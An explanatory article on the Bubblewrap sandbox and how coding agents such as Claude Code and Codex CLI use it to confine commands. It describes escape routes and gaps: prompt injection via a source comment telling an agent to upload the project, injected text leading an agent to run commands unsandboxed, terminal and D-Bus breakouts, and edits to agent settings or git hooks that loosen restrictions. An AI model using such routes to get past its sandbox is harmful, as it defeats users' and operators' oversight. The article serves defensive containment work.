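# Bubblewrap (bwrap): Linux sandboxing without root, and its use with AI coding agents

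## What Bubblewrap is and the Linux features it relies on

Bubblewrap is a small open-source Linux program that runs another program inside a sandbox, an environment in which that program can reach only some of the machine's files, processes and network connections. Its command is `bwrap`, and ordinary users can run it without administrator rights. It dates from 2016, and for most of the time since then the best-known software to use it was Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI now use it too. Both are coding agents, programs in which a language model reads and edits code and runs shell commands on a user's machine.

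Bubblewrap is needed because Linux normally runs a command with all the rights of the user who starts it. If a user can read a private key and send it to any server, so can a script that the user downloaded a minute ago. Container tools such as Docker can block most of this access, but they run as root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. Alexander Larsson, the creator of Flatpak, explained in *The flatpak security model* that anyone with access to Docker's control channel can get a full root shell on the machine. An administrator who gave every user Docker to confine risky programs would in effect give every user root. Bubblewrap's developers make the same objection in their README to systemd-nspawn, another container tool.

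Larsson compares Bubblewrap to chroot, an old Unix command that makes a program see a chosen directory as the top of the file tree. Unlike chroot, Bubblewrap doesn't require root, and it can isolate much more than files.

### The Linux features

Bubblewrap relies mainly on features already in the Linux kernel, the most important of which are namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one resource. Bubblewrap always creates a mount namespace, and the caller can request the other types.

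| Namespace | What it separates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | The file tree | A program finds `/usr` in its usual place but no `/home` |
| User | User and group numbers, and the powers that go with them | An ordinary user can mount a directory inside, but still cannot read root's files |
| Process (PID) | The list of running processes | A program cannot see the user's web browser, let alone stop it |
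| IPC | Shared memory and semaphores, which processes use to exchange data and take turns | A program cannot attach to a shared-memory segment that a database created outside |
| Hostname (UTS) | The machine's name | A program sees the name `sandbox` on a machine whose name is `laptop` |
| Network | Network devices and addresses | A program can reach a test server in the same sandbox, but no website |

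The user namespace makes the rest possible without root. Linux divides root's power into capabilities, which are separate permissions for different administrative tasks. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, for example, covers mounting file systems. An ordinary user normally has no capabilities, but gains them inside a user namespace, where they apply only to that namespace. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* calls the appearance of being root "a fictitious state", because the kernel still checks access against the real user's permissions. Bubblewrap uses these capabilities to build the sandbox and then drops them. By default, the sandboxed program has none left, according to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page.

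Bubblewrap fills an empty mount namespace with bind mounts. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at a chosen place in another file tree, either read-only or writable. Larsson's *Using bubblewrap in xdg-app* gives the example `bwrap --ro-bind / / touch ~/foo`, which runs `touch` with the whole disk mounted read-only, so the attempt to create a file called `foo` fails with the message "Read-only file system".

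Two more features limit what a program can do once it is running. The `no_new_privs` flag stops a process and everything it starts from gaining extra rights by launching a privileged program, so `sudo` cannot make anyone root inside the sandbox. Bubblewrap always sets this flag because launching such a program is the traditional way out of a chroot. A seccomp filter is a set of rules the kernel uses to allow or refuse a process's system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things such as open a file. Flatpak's filter, for instance, refuses `ptrace`, which lets one process inspect and control another. Bubblewrap has no filter of its own, so it loads one only if the caller supplies it.

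Unix domain sockets, which are channels between processes on one machine, can let a sandboxed program communicate with processes outside the sandbox. Programs usually reach a socket through a file path, and a bind mount can make it available inside the sandbox like any other file. Desktop programs use a socket to talk over D-Bus, the Linux desktop's messaging system. Bubblewrap's developers warn that a program with an unfiltered D-Bus socket can have commands run outside the sandbox, and they recommend a separate filtering program, xdg-dbus-proxy, for callers who need D-Bus.

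Landlock is another Linux sandboxing feature, but it lets a process restrict its own access to files and some network ports without using namespaces. For example, a program could give up the right to write anywhere except `/tmp`. Bubblewrap's manual lists no option for Landlock, so a developer who wants both has to apply Landlock separately.

### From a Flatpak helper to a separate project

Bubblewrap descends distantly from linux-user-chroot, which *Related projects* (sam.thursfield, 2016) described as a minimal sandboxing tool for build systems, and more directly from a helper program in xdg-app, the system that later became Flatpak. According to Flatpak's timeline, work on xdg-app began in December 2014 and the first version came out in March 2015. That June, Larsson (2015), in *[ANNOUNCE] xdg-app*, presented xdg-app as a way to run desktop applications in a sandbox without any root privileges,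 using user namespaces.

The helper was also useful outside the desktop. A build system, for instance, can run each build in a sandbox so that stray files on the host do not affect the result. But the code was, as Larsson put it, "a bit too tied to xdg-app", so the developers made a smaller, more general program from it under Project Atomic, a Red Hat effort to build operating systems around containers. Colin Walters, the other original author, announced it on the project's mailing list on 5 May 2016. Walters (2016), in *Introducing bubblewrap*, acknowledged that the developers had brought the code into Project Atomic without public discussion and that no security team had yet reviewed it rigorously. The first release followed on 2 June, and Walters (2016), in *bubblewrap 0.1.0*, labelled it unstable. Bubblewrap has since moved to the "containers" organisation on GitHub.

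Flatpak is still the model for how to use Bubblewrap. It gives each application read-only copies of its own files and the libraries it needs, and one directory in the user's home where it can keep data. Other programs use Bubblewrap more narrowly. GNOME's file manager, Nautilus, runs some operations through `bwrap`, such as thumbnail generation. The games platform Steam uses it to rearrange the file tree for a process and does not rely on it for security. Bubblewrap's developers accept its use both for security and for other purposes, so they call it a tool for constructing sandboxes and leave the security policy to the caller.

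### Two ways to work without root

Only a privileged process can create namespaces, so Bubblewrap needs privileges, which it can get from user namespaces. Previously, it could also get them from setuid, a flag on a program file that makes the program run with its owner's rights, usually root's, no matter who starts it. `sudo` works this way. A setuid Bubblewrap ran as root while it set up the sandbox, then gave up root's powers before running the user's command.

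In 2016 the developers had a practical reason to support installing Bubblewrap setuid, because Walters wanted it to run on CentOS 7 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, and neither let ordinary users create user namespaces. There was also a security argument. When the Debian developer Simon McVittie proposed the package for Debian, he described a tool that lets users start containers without giving them access to everything that user namespaces expose (McVittie, 2016, *Bug#823548*). Larsson cited CVE-2016-3135, a memory bug in the kernel's firewall code, which normally only root can reach. User namespaces let any user reach the bug and exploit it to become root. A setuid Bubblewrap did not expose the bug, because it never touches the firewall. Larsson concluded that setuid was in many ways the safer choice.

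That holds only as long as Bubblewrap has no serious bugs, and the developers designed it with this in mind. They argued that a small setuid program is much easier to audit than one like Firejail, a sandboxing program that combined setuid with many desktop features such as support for sound. They also made Bubblewrap access files with the rights of the user who started it, even while it held some of root's powers.

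Debian's notes for the package list three bugs, from 2016, 2020 and 2026, that let an ordinary user gain root through a setuid `bwrap`. After the 2016 bug, Bubblewrap's developers still defended the program as a sensible option for distributions that did not want to open user namespaces to everyone, though they added that the kernel was improving. Walters (2016) had already written, the day after announcing the project, that even conservative users would probably accept user namespaces eventually.

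Debian up to version 10 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux up to version 7 were the main systems that installed Bubblewrap setuid, and both stopped doing so in their next major versions (McVittie, 2026, *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*). By 2026, the remaining setuid installations came from an optional package for Arch Linux's hardened kernel, a build setting in Gentoo, or administrators who had set the setuid bit by hand.

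CVE-2026-41163 affected Bubblewrap versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 only when they were installed setuid, which is not the usual installation. A local user could take control of part of the set-up phase through the kernel's debugging interface and misuse the privileged operations available there. Debian counts the flaw among the bugs that led to root access, while Ubuntu's *USN-8288-1* (2026) describes only a possible bypass of sandbox restrictions.

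After the flaw was found, the developers phased out setuid mode. Bubblewrap's *Release 0.11.2*, of 23 April 2026, fixed the flaw and deprecated setuid; this version refuses to run as setuid unless it was built to allow it. Bubblewrap's *Release 0.12.0* removed that build option in August. The developers gave two reasons: other changes in the code had made setuid hard to support, and practically every modern distribution now allows user namespaces to some extent. Keeping an older version in order to use setuid is not safe. Version 0.12.0 also fixed a flaw in the handling of symbolic links that affects all earlier versions, and McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, reported that nobody had backported the fix to a version that still supports setuid.

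### The cost of user namespaces, and Ubuntu's restriction

When Bubblewrap runs without setuid, an attacker who exploits a bug in it generally gets only the rights of the user who ran `bwrap`, not root. But running this way relies on unprivileged user namespaces, which let ordinary users reach parts of the kernel that once only root could reach. In *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, written for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, Loutfi (2023) explains that user namespaces can replace many setuid programs and let applications build better sandboxes. Loutfi also warns that even if the namespace code were perfect, attackers could exploit bugs in the kernel interfaces it exposes, and cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits needed user namespaces as one of their steps. That figure covers only the exploits Google saw, so it is weak evidence of how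 often such attacks happen, but it does show that exploit writers often use this route.

The risk also extends to people who don't use Bubblewrap. A kernel that lets `bwrap` create user namespaces lets every other program on the machine create them too, unless something restricts this. The `--disable-userns` option stops a sandboxed program from creating more user namespaces, but it doesn't affect programs outside the sandbox.

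Debian, Ubuntu and others had long included a switch that turns off user namespaces for ordinary users. It breaks Flatpak and many container tools, so it was suitable only for emergencies. Ubuntu's newer restriction works program by program, using a kernel security module called AppArmor. According to Ubuntu's *AppArmor*, the module checks what a program tries to do against a profile, a text file of permissions for that program. The restriction was optional in Ubuntu 23.10 and became the default in 24.04. According to the 24.04 release notes, a program without a suitable profile falls under a default one, which lets it create a user namespace but denies it capabilities inside. The program then cannot mount anything or configure a network there, so it cannot build a sandbox.

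Ubuntu wrote profiles for dozens of programs but deliberately left out `bwrap`. Garcia gives a convincing reason in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*. Ubuntu Desktop comes with `bwrap`, which will start any program in a new user namespace, so malware could get around the restriction by launching itself through `bwrap`.

As a result, `bwrap` often fails on Ubuntu 24.04 before it has created the sandbox. *Ubuntu 24.04 and Bubblewrap* (2024) lists two typical errors: permission is denied when `bwrap` maps user IDs, or when it configures the sandbox's internal network device. Desktop software was also affected, including the Wikipedia reader Wike (OMG! Ubuntu, 2024). In mid-2024, Ubuntu's developers shipped a profile for `bwrap` after all, but users soon reported in Launchpad's *Apparmor* that it broke Flatpak applications. The password manager KeePassXC, for example,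 was denied permission when it handled its own settings file. The developers then removed the profile from the default installation and moved it to an optional package, `apparmor-profiles`, as the changelog on Launchpad shows.

An administrator on 24.04 therefore has three options. A simple profile that lets `bwrap` use user namespaces freely makes it work but also opens the hole that Garcia described. Turning off the restriction for the whole machine also works, but it removes the protection against kernel exploits for every program. The optional profile is stricter than either, though Ubuntu recommends adding it by hand only for administrators who know AppArmor well.

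Ubuntu 25.04 made a version of that stricter profile part of the standard AppArmor package. According to the release notes, `bwrap` may create a user namespace and set up the sandbox, but the program inside then moves to a tighter profile that denies it capabilities. Malware that launches itself through `bwrap` therefore gets a sandbox without those capabilities. Most ordinary uses of Bubblewrap should work, but the notes say the profile also restricts people who run `bwrap` as root, and some of what they do may still fail.

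## How Bubblewrap sets up a sandbox and what protection it gives

If the system lets `bwrap` create a user namespace, `bwrap` builds the sandbox before running the user's command. If a setup step fails, `bwrap` normally exits with an error instead of running the command in an incomplete sandbox. The order of steps below comes from the source code of Bubblewrap 0.11.1.

1. `bwrap` sets the `no_new_privs` flag and reads its arguments. For an ordinary user, it adds a user namespace even if the caller didn't ask for one.
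2. It starts a second process inside the new namespaces. The original process stays outside, drops any privileges it has and waits.
3. The second process mounts an empty file system that exists only in memory (a tmpfs) and makes it the top of its own file tree. The tree now has two directories: `/newroot`, which is empty and will become the sandbox, and `/oldroot`, which contains the host's files.
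4. It works through the file options in the order in which the caller wrote them. For `--ro-bind /usr /usr`, it mounts `/oldroot/usr` read-only at `/newroot/usr`.
5. It detaches `/oldroot` and makes `/newroot` the top of the tree. Host files that no option named now have no path inside the sandbox.
6. It drops its capabilities.
7. It loads the seccomp filter, if the caller supplied one, and runs the command.

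Bubblewrap has to load its seccomp filter late because a strict filter would block the `mount` calls that build the sandbox. An early version of *bubblewrap.c* (Larsson, 2016) already used nearly the same order of steps, but it entered the new directory tree with `chroot`.

The caller must compile the filter beforehand and pass it to `bwrap` as binary data. McVittie explained in 2024 that compiling filters inside Bubblewrap would have added a worrying amount of code for attackers to target in a program that some systems installed setuid.

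If the sandbox has its own process namespace, a small helper runs as process 1 inside it and the user's command runs as process 2, according to comments in Bubblewrap's code. When the command ends, the helper passes its exit status to the `bwrap` process outside, which returns it to the caller. The helper stays until no other process is left in the sandbox, and then the in-memory file system disappears. A web server that the command left running in the background can therefore outlive `bwrap`. The `--die-with-parent` option prevents this by killing everything in the sandbox when `bwrap`, or the program that started it, ends.

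### A worked example

The README in Bubblewrap's source package has a short command that starts a shell with little more than the host's `/usr`. The version here also adds a writable project directory and cuts off the network:

```
bwrap \
    --unshare-pid --unshare-net --new-session \
    --ro-bind /usr /usr \
    --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --bind ~/project ~/project \
    --proc /proc --dev /dev \
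    bash
```

Most programs and libraries are in `/usr`, and the symbolic link is needed because 64-bit programs look for part of their start-up code in `/lib64`. The `--proc` option provides the directory where Linux lists running processes, which here shows only those in the sandbox. The `--dev` option creates a small `/dev` that contains harmless devices, such as `/dev/null` and the random number generator, but leaves out the host's disks.

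Suppose Alice runs a downloaded build script in this shell. The script can read everything in `/usr` that Alice can read, because a bind mount shows the real files, not copies. If the script tries to replace a program there, it gets the error "Read-only file system".

The script can create, change and delete files in `~/project`. These are the real files, so the changes remain after the sandbox exits. To protect the originals, Alice can use `--tmp-overlay`, which keeps the script's changes in memory and discards them at the end, or `--overlay`, which saves them in a separate directory.

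If the script tries to open `~/.ssh`, where Alice keeps her private keys, it gets "No such file or directory". Bubblewrap created `/home/alice` inside the sandbox only because `project` needed a parent directory, and put nothing else in it. The script could create its own `.ssh` directory there, but that directory would exist only in memory.

The script can't contact a website either, because the new network namespace contains only a loopback device, through which programs in the sandbox can reach each other. It also can't reach a database on Alice's machine at `localhost`, because inside the sandbox that name refers to the sandbox itself.

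The README describes its command as incomplete, and some gaps remain. Bubblewrap passes on environment variables unless the caller adds `--clearenv`, so if Alice has set an API key in a variable, the script can read it. The script has no network access, but it could write the key into a project file that Alice later publishes. Without `--unshare-ipc`, the script can also use shared memory that belongs to Alice's other programs. And because the sandbox has no `/bin`, a script that begins with `#!/bin/sh` won't start.

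The order of the file options matters, because a later mount can cover an earlier one. If Alice wants the project writable but its `.git` directory read-only, she has to mount the project first and then `.git` on top. In the opposite order, the writable project covers the read-only mount, and `bwrap` gives no warning.

### A sandbox with the network left open

*#060* (Eddelbuettel, 2026) gives a longer `bwrap` command for opencode, another coding agent. Eddelbuettel, who develops packages for the statistics language R, uses the command when agents check package sources and look for bugs, and calls Bubblewrap a lightweight alternative to Docker for this.

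The command mounts `/usr` and several configuration files read-only. It makes the current directory writable, along with five directories where opencode keeps its settings and data. The sandbox gets an empty in-memory `/tmp` instead of the host's. The `--unshare-all` option creates new namespaces of every type Bubblewrap supports, and `--share-net` then restores access to the host's network.

Opencode needs that network because it runs entirely inside the sandbox and has to reach its language model. Eddelbuettel reports that the command works with cloud models and with models run on the user's own machine through ollama. With `--unshare-net`, opencode could reach neither. An agent that runs outside the sandbox and puts only its shell commands inside can block network access for those commands while keeping its own.

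Eddelbuettel's `bwrap` command keeps the agent away from `~/.ssh` and other projects. But it can't stop the agent from sending out what it can read, which includes the current project and anything private in opencode's own directories. This matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text containing instructions that its user did not intend. For example, an attacker could use a comment in a source file to tell the agent to upload the project.

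A smaller risk is that the command mounts the user's current directory. If that is the home directory rather than a project, the whole home directory becomes writable from inside the sandbox, including private keys.

### Protection depends on the arguments

Both commands use the same program, but they protect against different things because Bubblewrap leaves the security policy to the caller. According to the README, the arguments alone determine how well Bubblewrap protects the host. At one extreme, `bwrap --bind / / bash` runs a shell in a new mount namespace where all the user's files are still present and as writable as before.

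A later note in Bubblewrap's commit history says that if a caller chooses arguments that don't fit its own security model, this is not a vulnerability in Bubblewrap. The developers made one exception, for setuid installations, where Bubblewrap itself had to stop users from gaining root. Leaving the choice of arguments to the caller is reasonable for a tool that also serves callers who only want to rearrange files. But users learn very little about a product's safety from reading that it uses Bubblewrap. They also need to know which directories, sockets and networks the product makes accessible from inside the sandbox.

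In version 0.12.0, callers can pass `--not-a-security-boundary` to state that they want no protection. `bwrap` then prints a warning and continues after certain failures, such as being unable to make a subdirectory read-only. Without the option, these failures stop the launch.

The README warns about two mistakes that are harder to notice than a writable home directory. One involves TIOCSTI, a Linux operation that lets a program insert characters into a terminal's input as if the user had typed them. If a sandboxed program shares a terminal with the user's shell, it can leave a command there for the shell to run outside the sandbox (CVE-2017-5226). The `--new-session` option prevents this by disconnecting the sandbox from the terminal, and a seccomp filter that blocks TIOCSTI also works. Eddelbuettel's command has neither, so it is exposed on any machine whose kernel still permits the operation.

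The other warning concerns unfiltered D-Bus sockets. A sandboxed program can use one to make systemd, which starts and manages other programs on most Linux systems, run a command outside the sandbox. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because a program can send messages through a socket without changing any file. The `--unshare-net` option also doesn't block sockets that have a file path.

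`--ro-bind / /` mounts the whole disk read-only, so the sandboxed program can't write to it directly. However, the program may find D-Bus or Docker sockets under `/run` and use them to have another program write to the disk. Mounting only the directories that a command needs avoids this, though it takes more work to find out which ones it needs.

According to the README, Bubblewrap can also weaken a program's own sandbox. Some web browsers use seccomp filters to keep their child processes away from files. If the outer sandbox blocks the system call that installs these filters, the browser can't apply them. Anyone who runs browser tests under `bwrap` may therefore have to loosen the outer sandbox's filter to keep the browser's own working.

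### A flaw in the set-up itself

Even well-chosen command-line arguments only protect the host if `bwrap` carries them out correctly, which versions before 0.12.0 did not always do. If a sandbox included files from an attacker, links among those files could make `bwrap` create files on the host during set-up, with the rights of the user who launched it, usually not root. Unlike CVE-2026-41163, this flaw (CVE-2026-87766) affects ordinary installations as well as setuid ones.

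According to McVittie's August 2026 notice, Flatpak is affected if a user runs a malicious or compromised application, and similar application frameworks may be too. The notice doesn't mention coding agents. An agent's risk depends on whether it has `bwrap` create files or directories inside a project someone else wrote.

Some systems don't have the fix. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-87766 bubblewrap* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity and lists updates for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10, most of them from October. Debian's *CVE-2026-87766* lists a fixed package for Debian 13, but the developers decided not to patch versions 11 and 12 because the fix rewrites too much of the code.

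### The shared kernel, and the alternatives

Even if Bubblewrap has no bugs and its arguments are perfect, the sandboxed command still makes system calls to the host's kernel. If the kernel has a bug that the command can reach, an attacker may be able to use it to become root on the host and read directories left out of the sandbox, such as `~/.ssh`. A seccomp filter reduces this risk by blocking system calls that the command doesn't need. `--disable-userns` also helps by blocking access to the parts of the kernel that a program can reach only from a new user namespace. Neither removes the risk, because the command always needs some system calls.

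Bubblewrap's manual lists an option to limit the size of an in-memory file system, but none to limit total memory or processor time, so a runaway build can slow down the whole computer.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares several ways to confine the commands that agents run. Wang and Zheng built one of the tools compared, also called Sandlock, which combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor process that decides cases the fixed rules can't settle. The startup times come from the paper's comparison table.

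| Tool | What confines the command | Kernel that handles its system calls | Startup time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor | The host's | About 6 ms |
| Firejail or Bubblewrap | Namespaces and bind mounts, with seccomp | The host's | About 30 ms |
| Firecracker | A small virtual machine | The virtual machine's own | About 100 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute | About 200 ms |
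| Docker without root | A container with its own file system image | The host's | About 300 ms |

Startup time matters for agents because they run many short commands. At 30 commands a minute, startup would take nine seconds of every minute if each command took 300 ms to start, and less than one second if each took 30 ms.

The 30 ms figure for Bubblewrap is weak evidence, though. Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command, `/bin/echo`, on one workstation, with no sandbox, with Sandlock and with Docker running as root. They didn't time Bubblewrap, and they give no method or source for the 30 ms, which they also use for Firejail, a different program. The figures for gVisor, Firecracker and rootless Docker also lack a method or source. So the paper supports the claim that Sandlock starts quickly, but not that it starts five times as fast as Bubblewrap. The security tests don't compare the tools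 either, because Wang and Zheng ran them only on Sandlock, which passed all ten.

Wang and Zheng also criticise Bubblewrap and Firejail for lacking rules that limit network access by destination. This criticism is fair, because Bubblewrap by itself can only share the host's network or replace it with an isolated one. A caller who wants to allow a single website needs a proxy, a separate program that forwards approved requests. Their criticism of "weak filesystem semantics" is less convincing for Bubblewrap. Sandlock can hold back a command's changes to files until the user accepts or rejects them, and Bubblewrap's overlay options can do part of this, although the caller has to copy the accepted changes back.

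Landlock doesn't use namespaces, so it also works on systems that restrict them, such as Ubuntu 24.04. But Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later, while Bubblewrap runs on much older kernels.

Bubblewrap, Sandlock and ordinary containers all share the host's kernel, which leaves them exposed to kernel vulnerabilities. Wang and Zheng explicitly exclude these vulnerabilities from what Sandlock is meant to stop. gVisor puts its own kernel between the command and the host's kernel, which makes bugs in the host's kernel harder to reach, but some build tools run more slowly or not at all. With a virtual machine, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. For servers where several customers run code that may be hostile, Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine over Sandlock, their own tool.

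## How Claude Code and Codex CLI limit access to files

Before Claude Code had a sandbox, its main protection was user approval. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Most of the commands an agent proposes are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but users have to spot a rare dangerous command in a long run of safe ones. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of the launch.

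In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, using Bubblewrap on Linux and Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%, but doesn't explain how it calculated the figure, which doesn't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. In "auto-allow" mode, which users have to choose, sandboxed commands run without approval. In the other mode, Claude Code applies its usual permission rules to sandboxed commands too.

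OpenAI's Codex CLI had a Linux sandbox before it used Bubblewrap. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a version that limited file access with Landlock and blocked the network with seccomp. But OpenAI found that Landlock alone couldn't protect a repository's `.git` directory, where Git keeps the history and settings, if the rest of the repository was writable, and that protecting it required read-only mounts.

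OpenAI first wrote its own code for these mounts. In February 2026, it copied Bubblewrap's source code into Codex, but users initially had to turn on the new sandbox themselves. By 12 April, version 0.115.0 had made Bubblewrap the default on Linux, according to OpenAI.

Coding agents vary widely in their safety controls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven of them. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, had the simplest controls, which only limit cost and the number of steps. Codex had the most elaborate, with policy rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and sandboxes for three operating systems. GitHub's Copilot and the code editor Cursor also have built-in sandboxes. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on Linux, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex all rely on either Bubblewrap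 or Landlock with seccomp.

### How Codex arranges its mounts

Codex makes use of the fact that a later mount in Bubblewrap covers an earlier one. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a set of notes kept with the source code, describes the order as of April 2026:

1. Codex mounts the whole disk read-only with `--ro-bind / /`.
2. It mounts each writable root on top with `--bind`. A writable root is a directory in which sandboxed commands may write, usually the current project.
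3. It mounts protected paths read-only again. These are files and directories that stay read-only although they lie inside a writable root, such as `.git` and `.codex`.

Protecting `.git` matters because it can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before each commit. If a sandboxed command could add a hook, the script would run with the user's full rights the next time the user committed outside the sandbox. The `.codex` directory holds a project's settings for Codex, so a command that could edit it might loosen its own restrictions later. But `git commit` has to write to `.git`, so Codex normally needs permission to run it outside the sandbox.

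In a Git worktree, an extra working copy of a repository, `.git` is a small file that points to a directory elsewhere, and Codex protects that directory too. If a protected path doesn't exist yet, Codex mounts the empty device `/dev/null` on the first missing part so that a command can't create the path. It also mounts `/dev/null` when part of the path is a symbolic link.

To mount something on a missing path, `bwrap` first has to create a file there. If the path is inside a writable root, `bwrap` creates the file in the real project. CVE-2026-87766, the symbolic-link flaw fixed in Bubblewrap 0.12.0, affected this kind of set-up step. Codex's own check for links probably reduces the risk, but anyone who opens projects written by strangers should still install a fixed version.

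Users can also write rules of their own, and these can overlap. OpenAI gives this example:

```
"/repo" = "write"
"/repo/a" = "none"
"/repo/a/b" = "write"
```

The value `none` forbids both reading and writing. Codex applies the rules from the broadest path to the narrowest. For example, it makes `/repo` writable, then covers `/repo/a` with a mask that hides everything in it, including `/repo/a/b`. To make `/repo/a/b` accessible again, Codex creates an empty directory `b` inside the mask and mounts the real directory there with write access. A test program can then save its results in `/repo/a/b` but can't read `/repo/a/passwords.txt`.

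Users therefore don't have to work out the mount order, as they do when they call `bwrap` directly. OpenAI acknowledged that, until a fix in March 2026, Codex itself could lose one of the exceptions depending on the order of the mounts. The older Landlock sandbox is still an option, but it can't express rules like these, so Codex uses it only for simpler ones.

Mounting the whole disk would also expose the host's `/proc` to commands, so Codex gives each sandbox its own process namespace and a new `/proc`.

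### Hiding files that match a pattern

Many projects keep passwords and API keys in files whose names end in `.env`. A Codex user can hide them all with one rule:

```
[permissions.workspace.filesystem.":project_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "none"
```

The two asterisks stand for any number of directories, so the rule covers both `.env` and `server/prod.env`. It doesn't cover `.env.local`, because that name doesn't end in `.env`.

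Bubblewrap can mount only specific paths, not patterns, so Codex searches the project for matching files and masks each one before it starts the sandbox. It prefers to search with ripgrep (`rg`), a separate program, and sets it to include hidden files and files that Git ignores, which ripgrep normally skips. A typical `.env` file is both hidden and ignored by Git. If a matching file is a symbolic link, Codex also masks the file it points to.

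If ripgrep isn't installed, Codex uses its own search code. If ripgrep is installed but fails, Codex stops setting up the sandbox and doesn't run the command. This is safer because an incomplete search could leave a password file readable without the user knowing. OpenAI also added tests that run commands under this rule and check that the secrets don't reach the model.

The rule still has gaps on Linux. Codex makes its list before the command starts, so the command can read any `.env` file created while it is running. On macOS, Seatbelt checks the pattern itself, which avoids this problem. Users can limit the search depth with `glob_scan_max_depth`, presumably to save time in large projects, but Codex then won't find secrets in deeper directories.

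### What Claude Code lets commands read and write

Claude Code limits writing much more than reading. According to Anthropic's documentation as of December 2026 (*Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*), a sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a per-user temporary directory, and any directories the user has added. Claude Code keeps protected paths inside these directories read-only.

An earlier flaw in Claude Code, outside its sandbox, shows why a project's settings need protection. A repository could include a settings file that defined a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. Claude Code read this file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker's hook could run as soon as someone opened the repository. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.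 A sandboxed command that could edit the same file could also add a hook to run in a later session.

By default, a sandboxed command can read most files on the machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, these include `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds keys for Amazon's cloud services. Commands also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, including any secrets in them.

Users can narrow this with the `denyRead` setting and make exceptions with `allowRead`. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the May 2026 version of the documentation, gives an example that blocks the home directory except for the current project:

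```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

These lines have to go in the project's settings file, `.claude/settings.json`. In the user's personal settings file, the dot refers to `~/.claude`, so the project stays blocked. Blocking the whole home directory can also break tools that keep their settings there. Users can instead block only the directories that hold credentials, but they then have to remember all of them.

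The `allowWrite` setting lets commands write to additional locations. For example, the Kubernetes tool `kubectl` may need to write to `~/.kube`. Anthropic recommends allowing writes to that directory instead of running the tool outside the sandbox. It warns against allowing writes to shell start-up files such as `.bashrc` or to directories that contain programs, because a command could put code there that later runs without a sandbox.

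Claude Code merges the lists from the organisation's, the user's and the project's settings. A project can therefore add directories to the writable list, and a user who trusts a cloned repository is also trusting its sandbox settings. Administrators can make Claude Code ignore every `allowRead` entry except their own.

By default, Codex is no stricter than Claude Code about reading files. A command in either can read an SSH key unless the user blocks it. Codex's `read-only` mode and its default mode, `workspace-write`, can both read the full file system, according to an April 2026 note from OpenAI. Cornelißen reasonably calls Codex's default settings the strictest of the four agents, because the sandbox is on, the network is off and `.git` is read-only.

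According to OpenAI, Codex can hide chosen files, but it can also start from an empty file system and mount only the directories the user lists, plus system directories such as `/usr` and `/etc`. A secret the user forgot about then stays hidden, whereas `denyRead` would leave it readable.

### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Users can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It covers only shell commands and the processes they start, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow Claude Code's permission rules. If a user adds `~/.ssh` to the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, the shell command `cat` can't read the keys there, but the built-in Read tool still might. A permission rule that denies Read access to the directory is better because Claude Code applies it to the tool and adds the path to the sandbox's restrictions.

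Claude Code also starts other programs, including hooks and local MCP servers, outside the sandbox with the user's full access. MCP servers are add-on programs that give the agent more tools, such as access to a database. Users can sandbox an MCP server themselves with sandbox-runtime (srt), the open-source package Anthropic uses to build Claude Code's sandbox.

Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. In most sessions, these include commands the user types at Claude Code's `!` prompt. Users can also list commands to exclude, such as `docker`, which doesn't work in the sandbox. When the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude can ask to run it again outside it.

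That last exception means the user has to judge another approval prompt, which is the problem that led Anthropic to add the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can lead Claude Code to run a command unsandboxed. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off these retries, although commands on the user's exclusion list still run outside the sandbox.

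Codex's sandbox is on by default and covers more than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, its limits apply to both Codex's built-in file operations and the commands Codex starts. A rule that hides `.env` files therefore works for both, unlike Claude Code's `denyRead`.

Codex's sandbox probably doesn't cover MCP servers automatically. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) uses an MCP server as an example of what users can run with a separate command, `codex sandbox`. Users would hardly need that command for MCP servers if Codex already sandboxed them. Copilot, by contrast, runs local MCP servers in its sandbox by default, according to Cornelißen.

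Users can let Codex run commands outside its sandbox, although OpenAI has written that every command is "sandboxed from the start". Codex can request approval to run a command outside the sandbox, and the user can let a second AI agent review such requests. Users can also write rules that allow any command with a certain beginning to run outside the sandbox. These rules can permit more than they seem to. For example, a rule that allows `npm run` lets Codex run any script that the project defines, with the user's full access. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the sandbox altogether.

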